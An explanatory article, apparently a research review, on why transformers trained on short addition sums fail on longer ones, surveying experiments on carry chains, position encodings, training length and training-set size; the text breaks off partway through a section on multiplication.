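# Why language models trained on short numbers fail on longer ones, and whether more training data helps

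## Addition as a rule, and how a language model is trained on it

Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any in a model's training data. Most research on it concerns the transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A small transformer trained on sums of up to six digits can score almost perfectly on new six-digit sums but fail on nearly every eight-digit one. Researchers study the same problem in other symbolic tasks, such as copying a string of letters, but addition is the standard case. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that this is because extra digits change the size of the input but not the rule.

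### Column addition

To add 478 and 256, we write one number under the other, with the units lined up, and start at the right. 8 + 6 is 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the next column, 7 + 5 plus the carried 1 is 13, so we write 3 and carry 1 again. In the last column, 4 + 2 + 1 is 7, so the answer is 734.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, put the work of a single column into formulas. If a and b are the two digits in the column and c is the carry that comes in from the right, then

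- digit to write = (a + b + c) mod 10
- carry to pass on = (a + b + c) / 10, rounded down

The rightmost column starts with c = 0, and a carry left over at the far end becomes the leading digit of the answer.

No column can total more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. The carry is the only information each column needs from the previous one. The whole rule fits in a table of 200 entries (ten digits by ten digits by two carries), and adding two 5,000-digit numbers means using the same table 5,000 times.

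Usually a column's own digits determine whether it produces a carry. If they add up to 8 or less, it never does, and if they add up to 10 or more, it always does. If they add up to exactly 9, the column produces a carry only when it receives one. A carry chain is a run of neighbouring columns through which a carry travels, and it can be as long as the number itself. For example, 444,444 + 555,555 is 999,999, but 444,445 + 555,555 is 1,000,000 because the carry from the last column travels through all the others.

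### How a transformer receives and answers a sum

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single digits or groups of digits. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. They also find strong evidence that Google's Gemini 2.5 models give each digit its own token. Small models built for arithmetic experiments often use one token per character, so 478+256= becomes eight tokens.

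The model uses that string to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again. If the answer is correct, the first three runs produce 7, 3 and 4, in that order.

A language model's output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network with about 10.6 million weights from scratch, meaning that the weights started at random values. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in each example. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −ln(probability given to the correct token). If the model gives the 7 in our sum a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.99, it is 0.01. Gradient descent calculates whether increasing each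 weight slightly would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next batch of examples, many thousands of times.

The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the answers in the training set. It doesn't measure whether the model uses columns and carries, or whether it can add numbers longer than the ones it was trained on. A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule, so two settings of the weights can predict the short answers equally well, and have the same loss, even if only one of them would add eight-digit numbers correctly.

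Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. At each position, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, it forms a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it:

output at position i = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αᵢvᵢ

Each v is a list of numbers that the network computes from one token. The weights α are positive, add up to one, and are larger for tokens whose content is relevant to the current position; the network learns what is relevant during training. A transformer computes several such sums in parallel in each of its stacked layers. Column addition needs very selective weights. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) point out in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that each step requires only one digit from each number and a carry, and that the rest of the input is irrelevant to it. A longer addition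 problem has more irrelevant input to screen out.

Matching by content alone can't distinguish the 4 in 478 from a 4 in the units column, so a transformer also needs a position encoding, a signal for where each token stands. In the simplest version, the network learns a list of numbers for each position and adds it to the token's own list. Jurafsky and Martin warn that late positions get few training examples and may generalise badly. At one token per character, a sum of two six-digit numbers and its answer take up at most 21 positions, while a sum of two eight-digit numbers can take 27. If the training numbers had at most six digits, the lists for positions 22 to 27 never received a useful correction. The two digits of a column are also farther apart in the eight-digit sum, nine tokens instead of seven. Other encodings record distances between tokens or mark the columns directly, and the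 choice of encoding affects how long a sum the model can handle.

### Writing the answer from the wrong end

Column addition starts with the units, but a language model writes the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on the units. Baeumel and colleagues give the example of 147 + 255. The units add up to 12, so a one is carried to the tens. That raises the tens from 9 to 10, so a one is also carried to the hundreds, which go from 3 to 4, and the answer is 402. With 252 in place of 255, nothing is carried and the answer is 399. A model that answers directly therefore has to work out the entire carry chain in a single pass through its layers, before it writes anything.

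Random training data contains few of the hard cases, in which a carry passes through many columns. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten. For the units column of a six-digit sum to affect the first column, all four columns in between must add up to 9, which happens once in 10,000 sums. If the 50,000 examples that Barman and colleagues train on were all random six-digit sums, about five would meet this condition. A procedure that didn't handle long chains of carries would still get almost all the other sums right, so its loss would be only slightly higher than the general rule's. Such a procedure is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the training distribution without being the general rule.

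### Length, data and scoring

The training length is the largest number of digits per number in the training set. The training-set size is the number of distinct examples, whatever their length. People often confuse the two when they argue about "more data", though either can grow without the other. There are a trillion ordered pairs of numbers with up to six digits, so 50,000 examples cover one in 20 million, and the set could grow a thousandfold without including a seven-digit number. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, a theoretical analysis, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) conclude that raising the training length can be exponentially more efficient than adding examples.

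Training-set size is also different from the amount of training, since a program can go through the same examples many times. In its experiments on new examples of familiar lengths, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) varies the number of distinct training examples from 256 to 65,536 while keeping training computation constant. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the variety of examples and not from extra steps of gradient descent.

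Test examples are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training examples, with the same range of lengths, and out-of-distribution otherwise, which here usually means that they are longer. For a training length of n, Barman and colleagues count sums of n + 1 and n + 2 digits as near out-of-distribution and sums of n + 3 and n + 4 digits as far. Other experiments go much further beyond the training length. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), the models train on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and are tested at 20, 25 and so on up to 60.

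That study counts an answer as right only if the complete output is right, a standard called exact match. Scoring each token separately produces much higher scores. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary transformer with a training length of eight digits predicts every answer token correctly at lengths seen in training, but only about 59% of them at nine digits. The test supplies the correct earlier digits at each step, so one mistake cannot affect the next prediction. If errors at that rate were independent, fewer than 1% of nine-digit answers would be an exact match.

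### Slips and missing rules

A wrong answer to a long sum can come about in two quite different ways. Suppose first that a system does carry out the general procedure, but gets each digit wrong with a small probability p, independently of the others. Its exact-match score on n digits is then (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Error rate per digit | 6 digits | 8 digits | 20 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
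| p = 0.01 | 94% | 92% | 82% | 37% |

The score declines smoothly as the numbers get longer, with no sudden drop at the training length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the task length at which the success rate falls to a given level. For a success rate of one half, that length is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p), or about 69 digits at p = 0.01 and 693 at p = 0.001. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the length about ten times as long. A system of this kind already has the rule but needs to apply it more reliably.

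A model that never learned the general rule can have near 100% accuracy up to its training length and close to zero one or two digits later. Lee and colleagues concluded that their models had learned "a mapping function constrained to trained digit lengths" and not a flexible algorithm. Barman and colleagues call this sudden drop a cliff-like collapse. They would expect a gradual decline from a system that follows the rule but is short of memory or precision. They say the collapsing model has learned distribution-bound regularities, which are patterns that hold for the training examples but may not hold beyond them.

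If a model gets 95% of six-digit sums right and its only errors are occasional slips, its error rate is about 0.85% per digit, and it should still get 93% of eight-digit sums right. If it gets none of those right, slips at that rate cannot be the reason.

A steep fall in accuracy does not prove that a model lacks the rule. Raju and Netrapalli found that the simple formula fits badly for Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They suspect that the errors within one answer are correlated, and they propose a curve that stays near 100% for a while and then falls, which could look like a sudden drop on a coarse plot. Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate per step rises as a task goes on, partly because a model is more likely to make new mistakes when the text so far contains its earlier ones.

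The length at which accuracy starts to fall is better evidence, because there is no particular reason for accumulating noise to set in at the training length. If a researcher trains the same network once on six-digit numbers and once on ten-digit numbers, and the drop in accuracy moves from seven digits to eleven, the training data is setting the limit. Outsiders can seldom run this test on commercial systems because they do not know how long the sums in the training data were.

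Even a sharp drop in accuracy on sums longer than those in training does not show which ability the model lacks. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test two abilities at once, representing a longer numeral and applying the procedure to it. A network might have learned all 200 entries of the addition table and still fail on eight-digit sums because it pairs digits from the wrong columns.

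### What might move the limit

The question is which of four changes moves the point of failure, and whether any removes it. "More examples" means a larger training set with numbers of the same length. "Longer examples" means training on longer numbers. If raising the training length from six digits to twenty moves the failure from seven digits to twenty-one, the model can add longer numbers but still hasn't learned a general rule. "Worked steps" means training the model to write out intermediate results before its answer, in what researchers call a scratchpad, so that no single prediction has to resolve a whole carry chain. "Another model" means changing the network itself, including its position encoding.

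Experiments often change more than one of these at a time. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports an unusual architecture that trained on numbers of at most three digits and, in several runs, added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Other training schedules were less successful. Ordinary transformer experiments show far less length generalisation, but this system also learned from short traces of the procedure being carried out, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. Deployed assistants are a further complication because some can run programs. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it could execute code, usually computed the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

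## Experiments that train on short inputs and test on longer ones

In October 2026 Barman and colleagues tested length generalisation in six language models already trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 50,000 sums, then tested it on 2,000 sums in each length range. The table shows exact-match scores, averaged over three random initialisations, for the plain versions, which had no special help with digits or positions. Most of the model names end in the approximate number of weights, in millions (M) or billions (B).

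| Model | Training length | Up to training length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 30.18% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 | 36.42% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

SmolLM-135M got 15.85% of seven- and eight-digit sums right, whereas it would have got around 90% if it had made only occasional slips. Because that figure combines two lengths, the real drop may be even steeper. A model that solved just under a third of the seven-digit sums and none of the eight-digit ones would get the same score. GPT-2 small and OPT-125M scored zero, but their scores are weaker evidence of a failure to extend to longer numbers, since neither model had properly learned six-digit addition.

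Length alone does not explain the failures, because models fail at different lengths. Llama-3.2-1B solved 94% of sums with up to 15 digits and almost none with 16 or 17, while Lucie-7B got to 30 digits before its accuracy collapsed. Lucie-7B was also the only model to solve any sums three or four digits past its limit, but four extra digits is only a 13% increase over its training length of 30, compared with 67% for a training length of six.

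### Taking one failure apart

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) broke the step from two-digit to three-digit addition into smaller changes, because a score of zero doesn't show where the calculation goes wrong. The model was tiny, with a single layer in most experiments. It trained on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, padded with zeros so that every sum had the same layout, as in 49+07=056.

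Those sums contain all 200 entries of the addition table, so a three-digit sum never needs a column that was missing from training. A test on new sums of the same length proves little, because simple lookup can pass it. Shintani's lookup procedure used only the columns found in a random 80% of the sums and answered all of the other 20% correctly.

Shintani first changed only the layout of the sums, writing 49+07=056 as 049+007=0056, with an extra zero in front of each number and the answer. Exact match fell from 92% to 0.08%, averaged over five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). The longer layout adds three characters and moves the plus sign from third place to fourth, so the digits are no longer where the model learned to find them. Adding the same 10,000 sums in the longer layout to the training data raised the score on that layout to 44%, but accuracy on the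 original layout dropped to 59%, and the model still solved no three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds.

The next error was in the hundreds digit. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column produces a carry. A model can get this digit right in every training example by just copying the carry from the tens column. That shortcut fails on 241 + 320, where the hundreds digit should be 5.

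To check whether the model was doing this, Shintani compared the scores it assigned to the carry digit and to the true digit. This model was trained on both layouts and had position codes tied to the columns. It scored the carry digit much higher. Extra training on examples that contradicted the shortcut reversed this, while the same amount of extra training on familiar sums did not. After the training on contradicting examples, the model got the first two digits right on 69% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, up from almost none. But only 3% of the complete answers were right, because the lower digits were usually wrong.

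In this third problem, which Shintani calls conditional recomposition, the model can produce the correct upper digits but attaches the wrong lower digits to them. Shintani took a model in which the carry error was already weaker and trained four versions of it on equal amounts of different extra data. On three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds, the control version scored 42%. Practice on the upper digits alone made no difference, practice on the lower digits alone raised the score to 51%, and practice on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised it to 70%.

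A larger, two-layer model showed the same ordering. In at least 95% of its wrong answers that began with two correct digits, only the tens digit was wrong. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. In a separate run with ten seeds, training data aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those with a carry into the thousands, from 66% to 82%.

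The same quantity of other data helped much less in the controls, which is good evidence that these are different errors. From the carry-flag stage onwards, the model was training on three-digit sums, because any example whose hundreds digit is something other than the carry must include a three-digit number. The later gains are therefore not length generalisation. The evidence about unseen lengths comes from the start of the study, where adding two zeros to the question made a model fail even though its training data included every column it needed. Shintani did not run the stages across a wide range of model sizes, so larger models may not fail in the same order.

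### Earlier experiments and the effect of scale

Five years earlier, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, had tested T5, a family of pretrained transformers, at four sizes from 60 million to 3 billion weights. In these tests a marker after each digit gave its power of ten, so the models had more help than the plain ones above. When the training numbers had up to 60 digits, all four sizes solved at least 99.8% of additions at that length. The researchers then cut the training length to 50 and tested again on 60-digit numbers:

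| Weights | Accuracy at 60 digits, training length 50 |
|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% |
| 220 million | 86.2% |
| 770 million | 44.2% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% |

The largest model did best, but the 770-million-parameter model did much worse than the 220-million-parameter one. Even the largest needed long training examples to succeed. When trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, the three larger models all scored zero on 20-digit numbers. The same models could learn to add 60-digit numbers, so they failed at 20 digits because of the range of lengths in the training data, not the size of the task.

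Some of the errors had little to do with arithmetic. In one 60-digit sum, a model with a training length of 30 digits wrote the markers in the right order down to the 38th power of ten, then skipped ten columns to the 27th and continued correctly to the units. Nogueira and colleagues saw the same skipping across model sizes and ranges of length.

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of model size much further. They fine-tuned versions of Google's LaMDA language model with 244 million to 64 billion weights. One task, parity, was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The models trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and were tested on strings of up to 40. The other task was to work out the final value of a variable in a short Python program. The models trained on programs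 with 3 to 8 steps and were tested on programs with up to 19.

All the models were nearly perfect at the lengths in their training data and got much worse on longer inputs. A model with more than 250 times as many weights failed in much the same way. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helped only when the examples showed the intermediate steps. With those steps, models generalized to longer problems, and larger models did so better, so the fine-tuning result doesn't rule out other ways of getting large models to handle longer inputs.

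Lee and colleagues then found the same limit in the small network they trained from scratch. It was trained on about 100,000 sums of up to seven digits, with 16,650 examples at each length above one digit, and it failed at eight. A version with a training length of ten binary digits failed at eleven. They saw no model handle more digits than it had been trained on. They acknowledged that an earlier study had reported some length generalisation, but only in models with more than 100 million weights.

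Much of the later research has looked for aids that help models handle longer inputs. Without them, results in 2026 are similar. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* describes ordinary transformers as struggling with longer binary sums unless they receive explicit hints about position. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, all six architectures tested lose accuracy beyond eight digits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states that generalising reliably to inputs many times longer than those seen in training remains difficult, even with careful tuning of position encodings and training procedures.

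### Copying, reversing and other symbolic tasks

A model might fail on long sums only because it can't handle carries, which copying doesn't involve. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, T5 and DeBERTa, to copy numbers of up to five digits, then tested them on repetitive numbers of up to 80 digits, such as long runs of the same digit. DeBERTa copied numbers of up to five digits perfectly but failed on longer ones. Its accuracy on addition also dropped, from nearly 100% within its training length to 0% beyond it.

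T5 copied only 78% of the repetitive five-digit numbers correctly, even though that length was familiar from training. The researchers suspect that it copies by matching patterns, which becomes ambiguous when a digit repeats. In a string such as 22222, little besides position shows which 2 to copy next. The test therefore combines two separate difficulties, repetition and length.

Reversing a list was even harder than copying one. In reversing, the distance between each item and its copy grows with every item the model writes, while in copying it stays the same. Models trained on lists of up to five words often returned only part of a longer list.

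Qian and colleagues also prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model, with four short examples and no fine-tuning. It copied random numbers of up to 80 digits, but did poorly on repetitive ones beyond about 30 digits and on reversed lists beyond about 20 items. GPT-3's original training text may well have included long strings, so these inputs were longer than the examples in the prompt but not necessarily longer than anything the model had seen. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to the other pretrained models, but not to models trained from random weights, because the researcher knows everything those models have seen.

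In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks from scratch on 15 tasks, using inputs of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy classifies problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. For example, parity needs only one bit, which flips at every 1, while reversing a string requires storing all of it.

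The study compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state as they go. The LSTM is a recurrent network with a more elaborate state, and another version could also write to a memory tape and read from it. These are the scores on four of the tasks, as percentages of output symbols correct:

| Task | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent network with tape |
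|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 |
| Writing a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 100.0 |

Guessing would score 50% on all four tasks. On parity, the simple recurrent network succeeded, while the transformer was barely better than chance. The recurrent network's step-by-step design suits parity because the update for the 400th symbol is the same as for the fourth. On the other three tasks, the transformer and both recurrent networks without a tape scored between 50% and 63%, and only the one design of the four with a tape succeeded. Those tasks also require a growing amount of storage, so reading in order is evidently not enough.

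The scoring was generous because each figure is the best of ten random seeds, and the transformer's is also the best of five position encodings. Models also got credit for each correct symbol, even when the full answer was wrong. Near-chance results are therefore strong evidence of failure at long lengths. They are little evidence about inputs only slightly longer than the training data, because only about 2% of the test lengths were between 41 and 50.

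### Length and the things that change with it

A longer sum puts tokens in new positions, needs a longer answer and takes more steps to solve. Most of the experiments change all three together, but a few results help to separate their effects.

Lee and colleagues left a gap in the training lengths so that they could test inside the training range as well as beyond it. Their network trained on 7,655 sums of one- and three-digit numbers, with the answers written units first. It then failed on four-digit sums, as expected, but also on two-digit ones. Two-digit sums fit within the positions that three-digit sums had already used, and the training data included answers of two and three digits. But the arrangement was new, because the plus sign in training had always followed a number of one or three digits. The network had apparently learned separate ways of handling particular lengths.

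Anil and colleagues used a version of the parity task in which the length was fixed. Every string had 30 bits and every answer was a single symbol, so the test strings had no new positions. The training strings contained 10 to 20 ones, and the test strings contained 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% when the number of ones was within the training range and no better than guessing when it was outside. The researchers infer that the model counts the ones in parallel and then converts the count into an answer. If it learned the answer for each count from 10 to 20 separately, it would not have learned the answer for 21.

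The same study found that longer inputs don't always cause failures. A model trained on Python programs of up to 16 lines handled longer programs well if their longest chain of dependent steps was no longer than in training. In these tasks, the length of that chain, or the depth of the calculation, predicted failure better than the number of lines or bits. Shintani's layout test suggests that position matters too, since putting two zeros in front of the numbers doesn't make the sum harder. Unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar depth can evidently each cause a failure, and a long addition usually involves both.

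Chance also affects accuracy on longer numbers. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing only the seed used to generate the training data could change this accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points. Within a single run, accuracy on longer numbers began to fall while accuracy at familiar lengths stayed at 100%. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with different learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step, and different batch sizes, the number of examples used in each step. The models had almost the same loss on familiar lengths but very different accuracy on longer ones.

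One failed run is weak evidence that an architecture cannot learn a task. Qian and colleagues used a single seed throughout, so their exact percentages might change in a second run, although a drop from nearly 100% to zero is hard to attribute to luck. Delétang and colleagues saw failure in all ten runs, which is much stronger evidence about what gradient descent tends to find. It still doesn't prove that no successful weights exist, and they say only that their training procedure did not find any.

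## Experiments that vary the amount and range of training data

If a model trained on six-digit sums fails at eight digits, more training data could mean more six-digit sums, longer sums, a few long sums mixed into a short set, or more passes over the same sums. These changes have very different effects, and many of the experiments on them never test a model beyond its training length.

### More examples of the same lengths

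A model that learns six-digit addition from 50,000 examples must have done more than memorise answers, because the examples cover only one in 20 million of the possible pairs of numbers. If the training and test sums are both random, a test of 2,000 sums has about one chance in 10,000 of containing even one sum from training. (This estimate and the later ones about carries are rough calculations, not results from the studies.) Many experiments instead make every number length equally likely, so small sums such as 3 + 5 are common. Even then, for numbers of up to six digits, only about 9% of the test sums would be repeats. SmolLM-135M got 95% right in tests by Barman and colleagues. Something it learned must carry over to new sums, although that could be as limited as Shintani's lookup procedure, which reused columns from other sums of the same length.

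*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* measures how the amount of training data affects a small transformer's performance on binary addition. The network reads two n-bit numbers and writes the n + 1 bits of their sum. The researchers trained it separately on numbers of six lengths, from 8 to 256 bits, and with five training-set sizes. Every run processed the same total number of examples, so a network went through the smallest set (256 examples) 2,048 times and the largest (65,536 examples) 8 times. The test numbers were always the same length as the training numbers.

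The network solved only the small sizes, even by a generous standard that required just one of five seeds to get 90% of complete answers right with at least one amount of training data. At larger sizes, accuracy was still improving as the number of examples grew, and it differed widely between seeds. The researchers infer that the obstacle was learning the procedure, not a limit on what the network can compute. Because accuracy was still improving, 65,536 examples were too few to show how accurate the network would become with more.

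More examples did not help the network learn parity. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a set of 65,536 random ones contains every string many times, always with the correct answer, and further examples of that length would add no new information. The network still got only 50% to 59% of its own training examples right, depending on the seed, when guessing would score 50%.

The same study found that what each example teaches can matter more than how many there are. One task was to decide whether a list of connections between nodes contains a particular connection. When the training data gave only the final answer, small transformers failed to learn the task. The researchers then put the question before the list and labelled every connection in it as a match or not. Now 4,096 examples were enough for lists of up to 32 connections, and 16,384 were enough for lists of 64 and 256. (At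 128, the best seed reached 87%, just short of the 90% standard.)

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, looked for the smallest training set from which a transformer could learn a single step of the Collatz sequence. That step halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The training numbers and the 5,000 test numbers all came from the range 1 to 200,000, and the model had not seen any of the test numbers in training. The table shows how many training numbers the model needed, depending on the number base, to get 90% of the test numbers right within 30,000 training steps.

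| Number base | Digits needed to write 200,000 | Training numbers needed (two seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 5 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 4 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 5 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 6 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 18 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

Even in base 2, the model needed less than 4% of the numbers in the range. Carries explain the order of the bases better than input length does, since base 6 needs more digits than base 8 but less than a tenth of the training data. When a number is tripled in base 6, each digit passes on the same carry whatever carry it receives. In base 8, the digits 2 and 5 pass on a carry that depends on the incoming one, like a column that adds up to 9 in ordinary addition. A run of such digits can make the first digit of the answer depend on the last digit of the input.

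Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would need less data for this reason. When 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1, the bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones, which is good evidence that carries are responsible rather than some other property of the number 3. With slightly too little training data, accuracy on odd numbers in bases 8 and 16 fell as the longest run of these digits grew, and it still did with twice as many training numbers.

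Ordinary addition has a similar problem because long carry chains are rare. Only one random column in ten passes an incoming carry on, so each extra column makes a chain ten times rarer. The next table shows the longest chain that a set of random 20-digit sums is likely to contain. Chain length is the number of columns the carry passes through after the one that produces it.

| Number of random 20-digit sums | Columns in the longest likely chain |
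|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 500,000 | 6 |
| 5 million | 7 |
| 50 million | 8 |

Ten times as much random data adds only about one column to the longest carry chain the data is likely to contain. A researcher would need about 20 billion billion random sums to get a carry that starts in the units column and travels through all 19 others. Using longer random sums doesn't help much either, since 50,000 six-digit sums are already likely to contain a chain through four columns. To train a model on long chains, researchers have to construct them deliberately.

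### Larger training sets tested on longer inputs

All of these results come from new examples of the same lengths as the training data. Experiments that enlarge the training set without changing its lengths, then test on longer inputs, seem to be rare. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* includes tests on longer inputs, but always with 8,192 training examples, and Barman and colleagues always used 50,000.

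The most direct test is in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026). It uses regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. A small transformer reads a string and predicts the machine's state after each symbol. The machine for parity, for example, has two states, odd and even. For each of 125 languages, the researchers drew 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, trained on 80% of them and tested on new strings of up to 500 symbols. The transformers remained nearly perfect far beyond 50 symbols on some languages, but their accuracy collapsed soon after that length on others.

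Yang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 100 of the languages with 100,000 strings each instead of 10,000. Transformers still handled longer strings in the same languages as before and still failed in the others.

The design makes this strong evidence. The researchers kept only models with 100% accuracy at familiar lengths, so poor learning of the short strings can't explain the failures. The models failed even though, for each language, the researchers tried many combinations of network size and learning rate and used the one that did best on the longest test strings. But a tenfold increase in training data is modest, and the models had no position encoding, so the result doesn't settle what would happen with a thousand times as many sums.

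For addition, the closest experiment is by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*. They trained language models from the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on 8,192 to 524,288 sums of numbers with up to ten digits. They spread the examples as evenly as they could over all combinations of lengths. On new sums of the lengths used in training, more data improved the results until the gains levelled off.

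They tested longer numbers only with the largest training set, so the experiment doesn't show a trend. A model with 1.4 billion weights, already trained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned on the 524,288 sums, attempted 5,000 sums in which one number had 11 to 15 digits and the other had at most five. It got none right. Training on fewer sums couldn't have produced a lower score, so for this model the extra examples either made no difference to exact match or made it worse.

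When fine-tuned models gave wrong answers, they tended to cut off the digits beyond the training length and add what was left. They could apparently still add, but only as many digits as they had seen in training. Training on more ten-digit sums would not discourage this, since cutting off everything after the tenth digit never causes an error on a ten-digit number.

### Longer examples

Training on longer numbers helps. When Nogueira and colleagues raised the training length to 60 digits, models that had scored zero on 20-digit sums could add 60-digit ones. The test of length generalisation is how far beyond the new training length a model can still add correctly.

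Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, measured the effect of training data on small transformers trained from scratch. Their method gives digits in the same column the same position number. They also padded the numbers with zeros and wrote the answers with the units digit first. They counted a length as solved if the median exact-match score over eight runs was above 95%.

| Training length | Longest sums solved | Multiple of training length |
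|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 7 |
| 20 | 135 | 6.75 |
| 30 | 200 (the longest tested) | at least 6.7 |
| 40 | 200 (the longest tested) | at least 5 |

With a training length of 160, the same method reached 500 digits. Each extra digit of training length therefore added about seven digits of performance over the range the test could measure. The plain models in Barman and colleagues' experiments gained at most a digit or two. Training length can't explain the difference, because Cho and colleagues also trained models with ordinary position numbers, or none, on sums of up to 30 digits, and those models didn't do well on longer sums. Longer examples help a model more when it already has a suitable way of matching up the columns.

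These scores have two limitations. From each run, the researchers chose the version of the model with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. The models were never trained on those sums, but someone who had only short sums to choose by might have picked a worse version. The test also contains few long carry chains. In a random 200-digit sum, the chance that a carry passes through four or more columns is about 0.9%. A score above 95% is therefore good evidence that a model can line up 200 columns and write a full answer, but not that it can handle very long carries.

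Chance also affects how well a model handles longer numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got ordinary transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training by choosing a suitable format and position encoding. Their results varied widely with the starting weights and even with the order of the training examples, so comparing one run on a small set with one run on a large set provides very little evidence about the effect of data.

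Henry and colleagues varied the number and length of training strings together. In one task, the model must detect whether all the letters of a 15-letter alphabet have appeared. Only about one in 335,000 random strings of 15 letters contains them all, compared with 78% of random strings of 60 letters. Making the strings four times as long therefore makes complete strings about 260,000 times as common, which no practical increase in the number of short strings could match.

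The researchers trained transformers on many combinations of the number and length of training strings, with ten seeds, and tested them on strings five times as long. The models needed far fewer training strings when those strings were longer. With the same total number of training symbols, a few long strings could work better than many short ones. Their analysis predicts that this advantage shrinks once most strings contain the informative case, after which adding strings helps more than lengthening them. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove bounds on how long the training inputs must be for some kinds of transformer to generalize to longer ones.

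Addition differs in that short sums already contain the whole addition table, so the model doesn't need more of them to cover rare columns. It lacks practice with the new positions and longer answers, which no number of short sums can provide.

Training on longer examples doesn't always solve the problem. Yang and colleagues also tested a second set of 50 languages with more deeply nested structure, and raised the training length from 50 to 200 symbols. Transformers again handled strings longer than those in training for some languages, but for others their accuracy still dropped rapidly beyond 200 symbols.

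### A few long examples in a short set

If long examples help so much, a training set might need only a few of them. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues tested this on multiplication in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023). They trained a network on 5,000 examples of multiplying numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. It was nearly perfect on problems of that size but scored zero when the longer number had six digits.

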